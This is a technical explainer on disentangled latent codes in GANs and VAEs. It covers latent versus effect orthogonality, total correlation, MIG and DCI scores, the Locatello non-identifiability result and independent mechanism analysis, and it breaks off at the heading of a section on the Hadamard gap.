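# Disentangled latent representations in GANs and VAEs: what orthogonal directions mean and how they are tested

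## Latent variables, directions and the several meanings of orthogonal

An image generator is a function that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The entries in the code are the latent variables. They are called latent, or hidden, because a photograph doesn't come with the numbers that would produce it, so a model has to learn both a space of codes and a way of turning each code into an image. A code may have ten entries or several hundred, far fewer than the 786,432 values in a colour picture 512 pixels on a side.

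A factor of variation is a property of the picture that can change by itself, such as the position of an object, the colour of someone's hair or the way a face is turned. Researchers call a code disentangled when each latent variable carries one factor, so that changing one entry changes only the hair colour, for example. Discussions of disentanglement often use the word "orthogonal", which in geometry means "at right angles", to describe directions in the space of codes, changes in the picture or whole groups of directions. One of these kinds of orthogonality can hold while another fails, and all of them get confused with statistical independence, which is a different property.

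### Two ways to train a generator

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) over the codes z that could have produced it. The decoder takes a code and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over images, whose mean is used as the image. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator and turns random codes into images. These codes are drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, in which the latent variables are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

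Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the training images. That requires a sum over every possible code, which is out of reach for a neural network, so Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E, taken over codes drawn from q(z|x), is the reconstruction term. It measures how closely the image decoded from such a code matches the original. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The two terms conflict because reconstruction improves when each image has its own precise spot in the space of codes, while the KL term is smallest when the encoder assigns every image the same broad distribution.

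The encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent variable, but no correlations between them. The posterior q(z|x) is therefore a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which can stretch along the coordinate axes but cannot tilt. The KL term then has a simple closed form, ½ Σⱼ(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1). Kingma and Welling described the restriction in a footnote as a simplifying choice. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) later made it central to their explanation of why VAEs disentangle, in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

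The generative adversarial network, or GAN, came a year after the VAE, from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Here a generator G maps a random code to an image, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that an image came from the training data and not from G. Training adjusts both at once, in a two-player game:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

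The term in D(x) averages over training images, and the term in D(G(z)) averages over random codes. If the two networks can compute any function, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data. A GAN has no encoder, so there is no direct way to find the code for a given photograph. This makes GANs awkward to score with disentanglement measures that start from real images.

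In StyleGAN, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced, a small mapping network f turns the random code z into an intermediate code w = f(z), and the layers that build the image receive w. The space of these intermediate codes is called W. The distribution of z is a round Gaussian cloud, whatever the training images are like. If the training set lacks some combination of factors, the map from this cloud to the images has to bend around the gap, and a factor that might have followed a straight line follows a curve. The distribution of w depends on f, so f can undo the bending. The StyleGAN paper conjectures that training encourages f to do this, since realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) claims only that W is "less entangled" than the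 input space. It also notes that feeding different values of w to different layers can change details at different scales.

According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GANs are no longer the leading approach to image generation, but they remain in industrial use where fast, one-step generation or fine control over the latent code matters. The VAE has become a component of systems built on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It compresses images into the smaller codes that these models work on, and *Mage-Flow* (2026), which presents a newer image model, still calls it the dominant choice for that job.

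### Traversals and the idea of one variable, one factor

To see what a latent direction does, researchers move along it. They take a code w, a direction n of length one and a step size α, and compute

w′ = w + αn

for several values of α, holding everything else fixed. The resulting row of pictures is a traversal. Rolínek and colleagues reproduce one from a β-VAE, a VAE with an extra weight β on the KL term, trained on photographs of celebrities. A single latent variable runs through its range, and the face turns from one side to the other. Rows like this persuade people, and they should persuade them only a little. Each starts from a single picture, and the viewer's eye decides what has stayed the same.

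*Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), provides the informal idea behind most of this work, that a good representation should separate the factors that produce the data. In an image, these factors include light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces, and they interact, so a shadow can look like an edge where no object ends. Factors like these tend to change independently of one another, and only a few change from one moment to the next. Disentangling aims to keep the factors as well as separate them, unlike the older goal of invariance, which discards variation that a task does not need.

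The review gives no formula for this, and later authors condensed it in different ways. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, attribute the strict version to the review, in which a change in one dimension of the code changes one factor and leaves the others alone. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cites the review for a looser version, in which "just a few dimensions" represent each factor. The review itself supports the looser reading, since Bengio and colleagues expect some factors to need a group of numbers, such as the three coordinates of an object in space. Their conclusion also describes the variations of the factors as "in some sense orthogonal to each other", without specifying the sense.

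Even the strict version has a difficulty, which Rolínek and colleagues illustrate with a code of three numbers. Suppose an ideal code for faces has entries a for the angle of the head, s for the brightness of the skin and h for the length of the hair. Rotating this code can give a new first entry of 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h. The other two new entries also mix all three old ones, with different weights and some minus signs.

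The rotation loses no information, because a decoder that first undoes it produces exactly the same pictures. But a traversal along any of the new variables turns the head and changes the skin and hair at the same time. Disentanglement in the strict sense depends on where the axes point, so picture quality doesn't show whether a code is disentangled. The basic training objective doesn't either. A standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation, so a GAN that draws its codes from one produces the same images with the same probabilities under either decoder. Rolínek and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the VAE's lower bound, provided the encoder's Gaussians can have correlated variables.

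### Two inner products

The angle between two vectors is defined by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when this sum is zero. For a generator, we can take inner products in the latent space or in the output space, and the Jacobian maps directions in the first to directions in the second.

Write g for the generator, so that g(z) is the image. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the image with respect to the code. It has one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent variable. Column j records how much every pixel changes per unit of zⱼ, so one can display it as a picture in its own right, with large values where the variable has an effect. For a small step α along a direction a,

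g(z + αa) ≈ g(z) + α Ja

and Ja is the effect of the direction a on the image. Two directions a and b then have two inner products:

- a·b, in the space of codes
- (Ja)·(Jb) = aᵀ(JᵀJ)b, in the space of images

The two inner products differ only through the matrix JᵀJ. If it is a multiple of the identity matrix, they give the same angles. Otherwise the generator stretches some directions more than others, and directions at right angles in the space of codes can have nearly the same effect.

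The product a·b is the same at every code, but (Ja)·(Jb) can vary because the Jacobian of a neural network changes from one code to the next. Two effects can therefore be orthogonal for one face and not for another. Whether they are orthogonal also depends on how one measures differences between images. With the ordinary pixel dot product, two effects are orthogonal if they change different pixels, or if they overlap but their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. In either case, a person may not see two separate changes.

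### Four properties

**Latent orthogonality** concerns two directions in the space of codes:

a·b = 0

The coordinate axes of a latent space are always orthogonal. The first axis is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and their inner product is zero whether the model is trained well, trained badly or has random weights. Their orthogonality is therefore no evidence for or against disentanglement. Orthogonality is a real restriction when researchers search a trained GAN for useful directions off the axes, but they usually impose it themselves. Khrulkov and colleagues use only orthogonal directions because experiments had shown that this causes little loss of quality, several of the search methods produce such directions by construction, and the formulas are shorter.

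**Effect orthogonality** concerns what the directions do to the picture:

(Ja)·(Jb) = 0

For all the coordinate axes together, it requires JᵀJ to be a diagonal matrix. This is a substantive property, since most generators lack it. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go so far as to make it part of what a factor is. They require it at every code, and write it as J = QD, where the columns of Q have length one and are mutually orthogonal and D is diagonal with positive entries. Each latent variable thus has its own direction of change in image space, given by Q, and its own strength, given by D. (The Hadamard gap is one measure of how far a Jacobian falls short of this.)

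More than one code can satisfy effect orthogonality. Simon and colleagues consider the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by Cartesian coordinates or by distance r and angle θ from a central point. If the output is the position itself, the Jacobian columns for r and θ are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), and their inner product is zero at every point. The Cartesian columns are also orthogonal. Simon and colleagues prefer the Cartesian code because every combination of its values can occur on the field.

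**Subspace orthogonality** brings in factors that somebody has labelled. The StyleGAN paper describes the common goal of the various definitions of disentanglement as a latent space made of linear subspaces, each controlling one factor. A subspace here is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin, so a factor may occupy several dimensions. Let the columns of B₁ span the latent directions that carry one labelled factor, and let the columns of B₂ span those that carry another. The two subspaces are orthogonal when

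B₁ᵀB₂ = 0

This condition also uses the inner product of the space of codes. Unlike the orthogonality of the axes, it can fail, because the labels come from outside the model. It also does not depend on where the axes lie. The rotated face code above satisfies it, because the directions for head angle, skin brightness and hair length were rotated together and so stayed at right angles to each other. Importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) is a score that builds on this idea.

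**Statistical independence** involves no angles:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ p(z_d)

Latent variables are statistically independent when knowing any one of them reveals nothing about the rest. Total correlation measures the departure from independence, while scores such as MIG and DCI measure how well single latent variables match known factors. The variables in a VAE's prior and in the random input of a typical GAN are independent by design, so their independence is no more informative than the right angles between axes. Independence can fail, however, among the codes that an encoder assigns to a real set of images, or among the entries of w in StyleGAN.

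Factors that people regard as separate are often statistically dependent. Simon and colleagues give the example of hair length and gender, which are distinct but correlated in photographs. A code with one variable for each would fail the test of independence on such data, whether or not its effects were orthogonal.

Part of the confusion may come from principal components analysis (PCA), the oldest method of this kind. PCA finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance in a dataset, and the features it computes along them are uncorrelated. Outside PCA, directions can be orthogonal without giving uncorrelated features, and vice versa. Uncorrelated features are also not always independent.

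### A generator with two variables

A generator small enough to check by hand separates all four. Rolínek and colleagues use the following decoder, with two latent variables and an "image" of three pixels, to illustrate how a VAE weighs its variables:

- x₁ = 4z₁ + z₂
- x₂ = −3z₁ + z₂
- x₃ = 5z₁ − z₂

Since it is linear, its Jacobian J is the same at every code. The columns of J are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3, and their inner product is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4. So JᵀJ has diagonal entries 50 and 3, and both off-diagonal entries are −4. These values are enough to compute both inner products for any pair of directions.

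| Pair of latent directions | a·b | (Ja)·(Jb) | Angle between effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | −4 | 109° |
| Axes turned by 45°, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 23.5 | 26° |
| Axes turned by about 4.8°, (0.996, −0.084) and (0.084, 0.996) | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| (1, 0) and (0.080, 0.997) | 0.08 | 0 | 90° |

The axes are orthogonal in latent space, but their effects on the picture are not. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees keeps them orthogonal in latent space but leaves their effects only 26 degrees apart, so both directions change the picture in much the same way. Rotating the axes by 4.8 degrees instead makes both the directions and their effects orthogonal. In the last pair, the effects are exactly orthogonal, but the latent directions are slightly off.

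Subspace orthogonality depends on which properties of the pixels are labelled. Suppose the two properties are the weighted sums 4x₁ + 3x₂ and 2x₁ + 5x₂. Substituting the formulas for the pixels gives 7(z₁ + z₂) and 7(z₂ − z₁). Moving along the latent direction (1, 1) changes the first sum and leaves the second unchanged, and moving along (1, −1) does the reverse. These directions are at right angles, so subspace orthogonality holds, even though each coordinate axis changes both properties and the two directions' effects on the pixels, shown in the table, are not at right angles. If the second property were instead x₁ − x₂, which equals 7z₁, the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart, and subspace orthogonality would fail with the same generator.

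Whether latent variables are independent depends on the distribution of the codes, so it cannot be read from the matrix. If the codes come from a standard normal distribution, z₁ and z₂ are independent, and so are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, because the distribution is the same in every direction. If the codes are instead drawn uniformly from a square centred on the origin, z₁ and z₂ are still independent, but their sum and difference are not, since the difference must be near zero when the sum is near its maximum. If the codes are normal with a correlation of 0.8 between z₁ and z₂, the numbers in the table stay the same, but the latent variables are dependent. The coordinates along the pair of axes turned by 4.8 degrees are also dependent, even though their effects are orthogonal. Among pairs of axes at right angles, only the pair turned by 45 degrees has independent coordinates, and its effects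 on the picture are 26 degrees apart.

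## The statistical view: factors are independent variables

The statistical view takes its definition of a factor from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. Suppose two people talk in a room, and two microphones each record their voices mixed in different, unknown proportions. ICA recovers the voices, up to their order and volume, by finding two combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent. In symbols, the recordings are x = Az, where z holds the voices and A the mixing weights, and ICA finds a matrix W that makes the entries of Wx independent.

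The method works because mixing independent sources usually destroys their independence, as it did for the codes drawn from a square. If at most one source is normally distributed, only the true sources, possibly reordered or rescaled, come out independent. The model is then identifiable, which means that the data alone determine the sources up to those harmless changes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) credit Comon (1994) with this result and call it a milestone in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

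This definition of a factor is attractive because it needs no labels or human judge, has a right answer, and gives a training method something to optimise. It also fits many pictures. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of handwritten digits, and treats three plainly visible factors as independent: which digit was written, how far it leans and how thick the stroke is. A model with one variable for each would describe most of the differences between two such pictures.

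Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, add practical reasons for doing without labels: human labelling is expensive and inconsistent, and it leaves out factors that people find hard to notice. They assume that a fixed number of independent factors generated the data, so they want the codes of the training images to have independent entries too. They call their definition of disentanglement "clearly a simplistic one" because it allows no correlations between factors and no hierarchies, and they think it suits synthetic images better than most realistic ones.

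### Where independence enters a VAE's training

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL term of the VAE's objective by β, where β is greater than 1. Its codes looked more disentangled than those of an ordinary VAE, but the reason wasn't obvious from the formula. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues found an explanation by splitting the KL term into three parts.

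Number the training images from 1 to N, and write q(z|n) for the distribution that the encoder assigns to image n. The average of these distributions,

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|n)

is the aggregate posterior, the cloud of codes that the whole training set produces. Write q(zⱼ) for the distribution of the single variable zⱼ within that cloud. The KL term, averaged over the training set, is the expected value of log q(z|n) − log p(z), for a random image n and a code z drawn from q(z|n). Adding and subtracting log q(z) and Σⱼ log q(zⱼ) changes nothing, and since the prior p(z) is a product of the p(zⱼ), the terms regroup as

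log [q(z|n)/p(z)] = log [q(z|n)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

Taking the expected value of each piece gives

average KL = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

None of the three parts can be negative. The first part, I(z; n), is the mutual information between code and image, which measures how much information a code contains about which image it came from. The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent across the training set. It is about 0.74 bits for two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The last part compares each variable's individual distribution with its prior.

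A β-VAE penalises dependence between latent variables, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is why it works. But it also penalises the mutual information between the image and the code by the same factor, which makes reconstructions blurrier. If β is too high, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors. Later methods avoid putting the extra weight on mutual information.

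Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE applies β only to the total correlation. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) observe that the ordinary KL term is an upper bound on KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), so every VAE already has some pressure towards independent codes. Their DIP-VAE adds λ times a distance between q(z) and p(z). If that distance is the KL divergence, the weights on the three parts are as follows.

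| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-variable KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |

None of these methods can compute the total correlation exactly during training, because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. The β-TCVAE estimates it from small batches with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no extra network. FactorVAE shuffles each latent variable separately among the images in a batch, which removes any dependence between the variables but keeps each variable's own distribution. A discriminator, as in a GAN, learns to distinguish the shuffled codes from real ones, and its output gives an estimate of the total correlation. DIP-VAE instead pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity, which removes correlations but not every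 kind of dependence.

Moving the weight helped in early tests. In a workshop version of the FactorVAE paper, Kim and Mnih compared β-VAE and FactorVAE on small pictures of simple shapes, with ten random starts each. At its most disentangled setting, β-VAE had a reconstruction error of over 60, compared with about 40 for FactorVAE, which also scored higher for disentanglement. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAEs on similar shapes and on synthetic faces, and found that settings with a lower average total correlation had clearly higher disentanglement scores. Removing the penalty on mutual information changed little, which supports their claim that total correlation is the part that matters.

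Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that if an encoder assigns every image the prior distribution, the total correlation is exactly zero but the code carries no information. About half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly, even though the runs differed only in their random start.

Chen and colleagues also tested how far the method depends on its assumption that factors are independent. They held everything in the face dataset fixed except the two angles of the head, then sampled the poses unevenly, so that in one version the angles were correlated. The most likely pose appeared four times as often as the least likely. The β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, though the chance of a good run fell when the sampling was uneven. This is mildly reassuring, since real photographs are never a balanced sample, but the dependencies in a collection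 of celebrity portraits are stronger than those tested here.

### InfoGAN

The entries of a GAN's random input are already independent, but the generator can use them in any combination. InfoGAN therefore splits the input into noise z and a short code c with independent entries, and rewards the generator for producing images from which c can be recovered. The extra reward is λ times the mutual information I(c; G(z, c)) between the code and the image.

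Computing that quantity would require the true distribution of c given an image, so InfoGAN trains a further network Q to guess it and maximises a lower bound:

I(c; G(z, c)) ≥ E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

Here H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how unpredictable the code is. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds very little computation.

For handwritten digits, the InfoGAN paper uses one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables. In the test with the ten-valued variable, the bound quickly rose to its maximum of about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, so Q could recover the value from the image almost without error. An ordinary GAN with the same Q attached did not learn this connection. The ten values mostly corresponded to the ten digits, and matching each value to a digit classified real images with 5% error. The continuous variables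 controlled slant and width. On synthetic faces, InfoGAN learned variables for pose, elevation and lighting, as well as for face width, which nobody had labelled.

The β-VAE penalises mutual information between code and image, while InfoGAN rewards it, yet both produce codes that look disentangled. The two quantities are not quite the same, since the β-VAE's uses real images and InfoGAN's uses generated ones. Still, the similar results make it harder to believe that reducing mutual information is what disentangles the code, which is part of why Kim and Mnih leave that term unpenalised.

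### Two scores: MIG and DCI

Most of this evidence so far comes from looking at traversals or from scores that need explaining. The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced alongside the β-TCVAE, requires a dataset whose factors v₁, …, v_K are known. For each factor, one estimates its mutual information with every latent variable and divides by the factor's entropy, so that 1 means the variable determines the factor and 0 means it reveals nothing. The gap is the highest of these values minus the second highest. Averaged over the factors, this gives

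MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

A score of 1 means that each factor has one latent variable that determines it and that no other variable reveals anything about it.

DCI comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They train one regression model per factor to predict it from the whole code, using a method that also reports how much each latent variable contributed. The result is a table R, in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of variable i for predicting factor j. Three scores follow from it:

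- Disentanglement concerns the rows. Divide row i by its sum, so that it reads as a set of probabilities, and compute Dᵢ = 1 − H(row i), with the entropy H scaled to run from 0 to 1. Dᵢ is 1 if the variable matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average that weights each variable by its share of the total importance, so unused variables hardly count.
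- Completeness does the same for the columns. It is 1 if a single variable predicts the factor and 0 if all variables contribute equally.
- Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better.

Eastwood and Williams tested their DCI metric on 64-by-64-pixel images of a teapot with five independent factors, two for orientation and three for colour. With linear regression, the disentanglement scores were 0.29 for PCA, 0.67 for a VAE, 0.66 for a β-VAE and 0.75 for InfoGAN. With random forests, which can fit nonlinear relationships, the same codes scored 0.50, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91. Only the VAE and β-VAE swapped ranks, but InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE shrank from 0.09 to 0.01. DCI scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which regression method produced them.

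The two scores also measure different things. Suppose two factors each take the values −1 and 1, and a model stores 2v₁ + v₂ in its first latent variable and noise in its second. The first variable takes four distinct values, which determine both factors, so each factor has a gap of 1 and MIG is perfect, even though traversing that variable changes both factors. With a regression method flexible enough to decode the four values, DCI disentanglement is 0 and completeness is 1. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes MIG as really a measure of completeness.

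### A rotation by 45 degrees

A simple example is a set of pictures of a ball that is on the left or right and small or large, with all four combinations equally common. A perfectly disentangled code uses its first variable, z₁, for position and its second, z₂, for size, and each is either −1 or 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces z₁ and z₂ with c₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and c₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

| Picture | Original code | Rotated code |
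|---|---|---|
| Left, small | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Left, large | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Right, small | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Right, large | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Each picture still has its own code, so no information is lost. In the original code, the first variable carries one bit about position and the second carries none, and MIG, disentanglement and completeness are all 1.

In the rotated code, c₁ determines the ball's position when c₁ is −1.41 or 1.41, which happens half the time. When c₁ is 0, the ball is equally likely to be on either side. On average, c₁ therefore carries half a bit about position. c₂ also carries half a bit about position for the same reason, so the gap between them is zero. The same is true for size, so MIG falls from 1 to 0.

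For DCI, linear regression recovers position as (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and size as (c₁ − c₂)/√2. All four weights have magnitude 0.71, so every row and column of the importance table is evenly split. Disentanglement and completeness are therefore both 0, even though the prediction error is also 0. With linear regression weights, rotating the axes by only 10 degrees lowers disentanglement from 1 to 0.39.

Chen and colleagues designed the gap to behave this way, because they count a code as entangled if its variables do not line up with the factors. Eastwood and Williams are more cautious, noting that if the factors have a distribution that looks the same in every direction, a model can recover them only up to a rotation. Disentanglement and completeness then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, they say, but informativeness remains valid. Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality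 in Representations of Generative Models*, go further and propose a score, IWO, that does not change under rotation.

### Independent codes without end

Defenders of the statistical view have a good answer to the example of the ball. The rotated variables are not independent, since whenever one is zero the other is not. Their total correlation is one bit, compared with zero for the original code, so a penalty on total correlation would favour the original axes, as ICA would.

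Independence is not enough to identify the factors when they follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating two of them by 45 degrees gives variables that are still independent, but each now carries half a bit of information about each of the two original factors. Linear ICA avoids this problem by assuming a different distribution, but that doesn't work with neural networks, because they can transform the codes nonlinearly as well as rotate them.

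Suppose the two latent variables are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The following steps, from the proof by Locatello and colleagues, mix them completely:

1. Convert each variable separately to a standard normal one, by replacing it with the point on the bell curve that has the same share of probability below it.
2. Rotate the resulting pair by 45 degrees. It is still a pair of independent standard normal variables.
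3. Convert each variable back to a uniform one by reversing the first step.

The code (0.5, 0.6) becomes about (0.57, 0.43), and (0.5, 0.9) becomes about (0.82, 0.18), so changing only the second original variable changes both new ones. But the new variables are also independent and uniform on the same square, so their total correlation is zero. A decoder that first undoes the three steps produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original decoder.

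The theorem generalises this to any code z of two or more independent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere. Someone who sees only images cannot tell whether z or f(z) generated them. If a method recovers z perfectly, its output is still wholly entangled with respect to f(z).

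Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that ICA specialists had known since a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that independence alone does not identify the original factors when the mixing is nonlinear. An older construction, due to Darmois, shows this for any data with a density. Let x₁ and x₂ be two observed quantities, however they depend on each other. Define u₁ as the probability that the first quantity is below x₁, and u₂ as the probability that the second is below x₂ among cases with the same x₁. Then u₂ is uniform for every value of x₁, so u₁ and u₂ are independent. If x₁ was a mixture of two factors, u₁ is still a function of that mixture. Starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different independent code.

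Even where independence favours one of two natural codes, the preference may depend on an incidental detail, such as the shape of the region in which an object can appear. Simon and colleagues observe that if a ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a field, independence favours Cartesian over polar coordinates. This is true of a rectangular field with its sides along the axes. On a circular field, however, distance from the centre and angle are independent, while the Cartesian coordinates are not, so the same criterion would favour the polar code.

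The theorem covers arbitrary models and data, so disentangling may still be possible in practice. Real methods have inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, such as the VAE's diagonal posterior. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires such biases in both the model and the data, and that researchers should state which ones they use. This is a problem for the statistical view, which relied on independence to identify the factors.

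### Twelve thousand models

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the inductive biases of existing methods work. They trained six kinds of VAE: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which lets the KL term grow gradually during training. They used six penalty strengths for each kind, 50 random seeds for each strength, and seven datasets with known factors, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. The datasets were pictures of toys, cars, simple rooms and flat shapes, with four versions of the shapes that differed in colour and background. The 2020 version of the paper added photographs of a robot arm, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models.

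The penalties largely had their intended effect on codes drawn at random from the encoder's distributions, which became less correlated as the penalty grew. In practice, however, people use the mean of each distribution as the code, and for most methods the means became more correlated. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises correlations between the means directly.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A lucky seed was often enough for a bad setting to beat a good one, and no method was consistently best. These results weaken the earlier evidence for the β-TCVAE, which came from two datasets and from values of β that Chen and colleagues chose using MIG, a score that requires knowing the true factors.

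Bad runs matter more because they seem impossible to recognise without labels. Reconstruction error, estimated total correlation and the training objective did not reliably track the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues then tested whether settings carry over from one dataset to another. A setting that had scored best on the same dataset and measure, but with another seed, did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% when the setting came from a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure also differed, which is hardly better than chance.

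Almost all of the scores were strongly correlated on most versions of the flat shapes and mildly correlated elsewhere, with MIG and DCI disentanglement among the closest pairs. Two scores could still rank individual models differently. Locatello and colleagues show traversals from two models of the room pictures that look about equally disentangled. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94). Changing only the method for estimating how strongly variables and factors are related could also change the ranking, so Locatello and colleagues advise computing DCI with more than one method.

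In the last test, Locatello and colleagues examined whether disentangled codes are useful. A common hope is that a later model can learn from fewer examples if each factor has its own variable. To test this, they trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, using between 10 and 10,000 examples, and divided the accuracy at 100 examples by the accuracy at 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. Their classifiers were more accurate on the flat shapes and to some extent on the rooms, though perhaps only because some of the scores also reward codes that contain more information. The researchers note that the test is narrow, since few of the models were well disentangled and it did not cover uses such as interpretability.

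### Bringing in something besides the images

Those who hold the statistical view have mostly accepted the theorem that images alone can't identify independent factors. They now try to identify the factors from images together with an auxiliary variable u, which might be a class label, the time the picture was taken or the conditions of an experiment. The factors then have to be independent only among images with the same u, and their distributions have to change as u changes.

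Two normally distributed factors show why this helps. Suppose that both have variance 1 in the morning, and that in the afternoon the first has variance 4 while the second still has variance 1. If a code is rotated by 45 degrees from the factors, its two variables are independent in the morning but have a correlation of 0.6 in the afternoon. Only rotations that align the axes with the factors, perhaps in another order or with a sign reversed, keep the variables independent at both times. This one change of variance rules out the wrong rotations, but ruling out all codes that mix the factors nonlinearly takes stronger conditions on how the distributions vary.

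Hyvärinen and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the condition as factors that are independent given u and "sufficiently modulated" by it. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to VAEs, with a prior that depends on u and a decoder that never maps two codes to the same image. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) relaxes the independence requirement by letting the factors influence one another through a causal graph, in which each factor is a function of its parents and its own noise. It gives conditions under which auxiliary information, which can consist of directly observed sources, makes the factors identifiable.

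This also helps the statistical view account for hair length and gender, which are dependent in photographs. With gender as the auxiliary variable, hair length can differ between men and women by any amount, provided that it is independent of the other factors within each group. But someone must then label the gender of every person in the training set, which gives up part of what made independence attractive as a definition. The guarantees also hold only in the limit of infinite data. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), neither the 2019 result nor its VAE version specifies how many images are enough.

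## The geometric view: factors change the image in orthogonal ways

An auxiliary variable makes factors identifiable by providing information in addition to the images. The geometric view instead restricts the generator. It defines a factor by how it changes the image, and two factors count as distinct when their effects are orthogonal at every latent code. This definition does not depend on the distribution of the factors.

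The geometric view is attractive for factors such as hair length and gender, whose correlation depends on whose photographs are in the dataset. Adding pictures of long-haired men weakens the correlation, but longer hair still changes a portrait in the same way. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) makes the same point in general terms: if factors are characterised by how they act on the observed values, changing how often each combination appears does not change what the factors are.

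### Independent mechanisms

The idea came from research on causality. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the principle that a causal process consists of modules that do not inform or influence one another. For two people talking in a room with two microphones, this principle usually means that what they say is unrelated to where the microphones stand. The paper extends the principle to the speakers' positions. Nobody chose one position to suit the other, so how one voice reaches the microphones should give no information about how the other does.

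This independence is not statistical, since there is only one room and its layout does not vary. Gresele and colleagues formalize it using the fact that two directions chosen at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. They therefore require the Jacobian columns to be orthogonal and call the approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA). They still assume that the sources are statistically independent, so IMA in its original form supplements ICA.

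### The Hadamard gap

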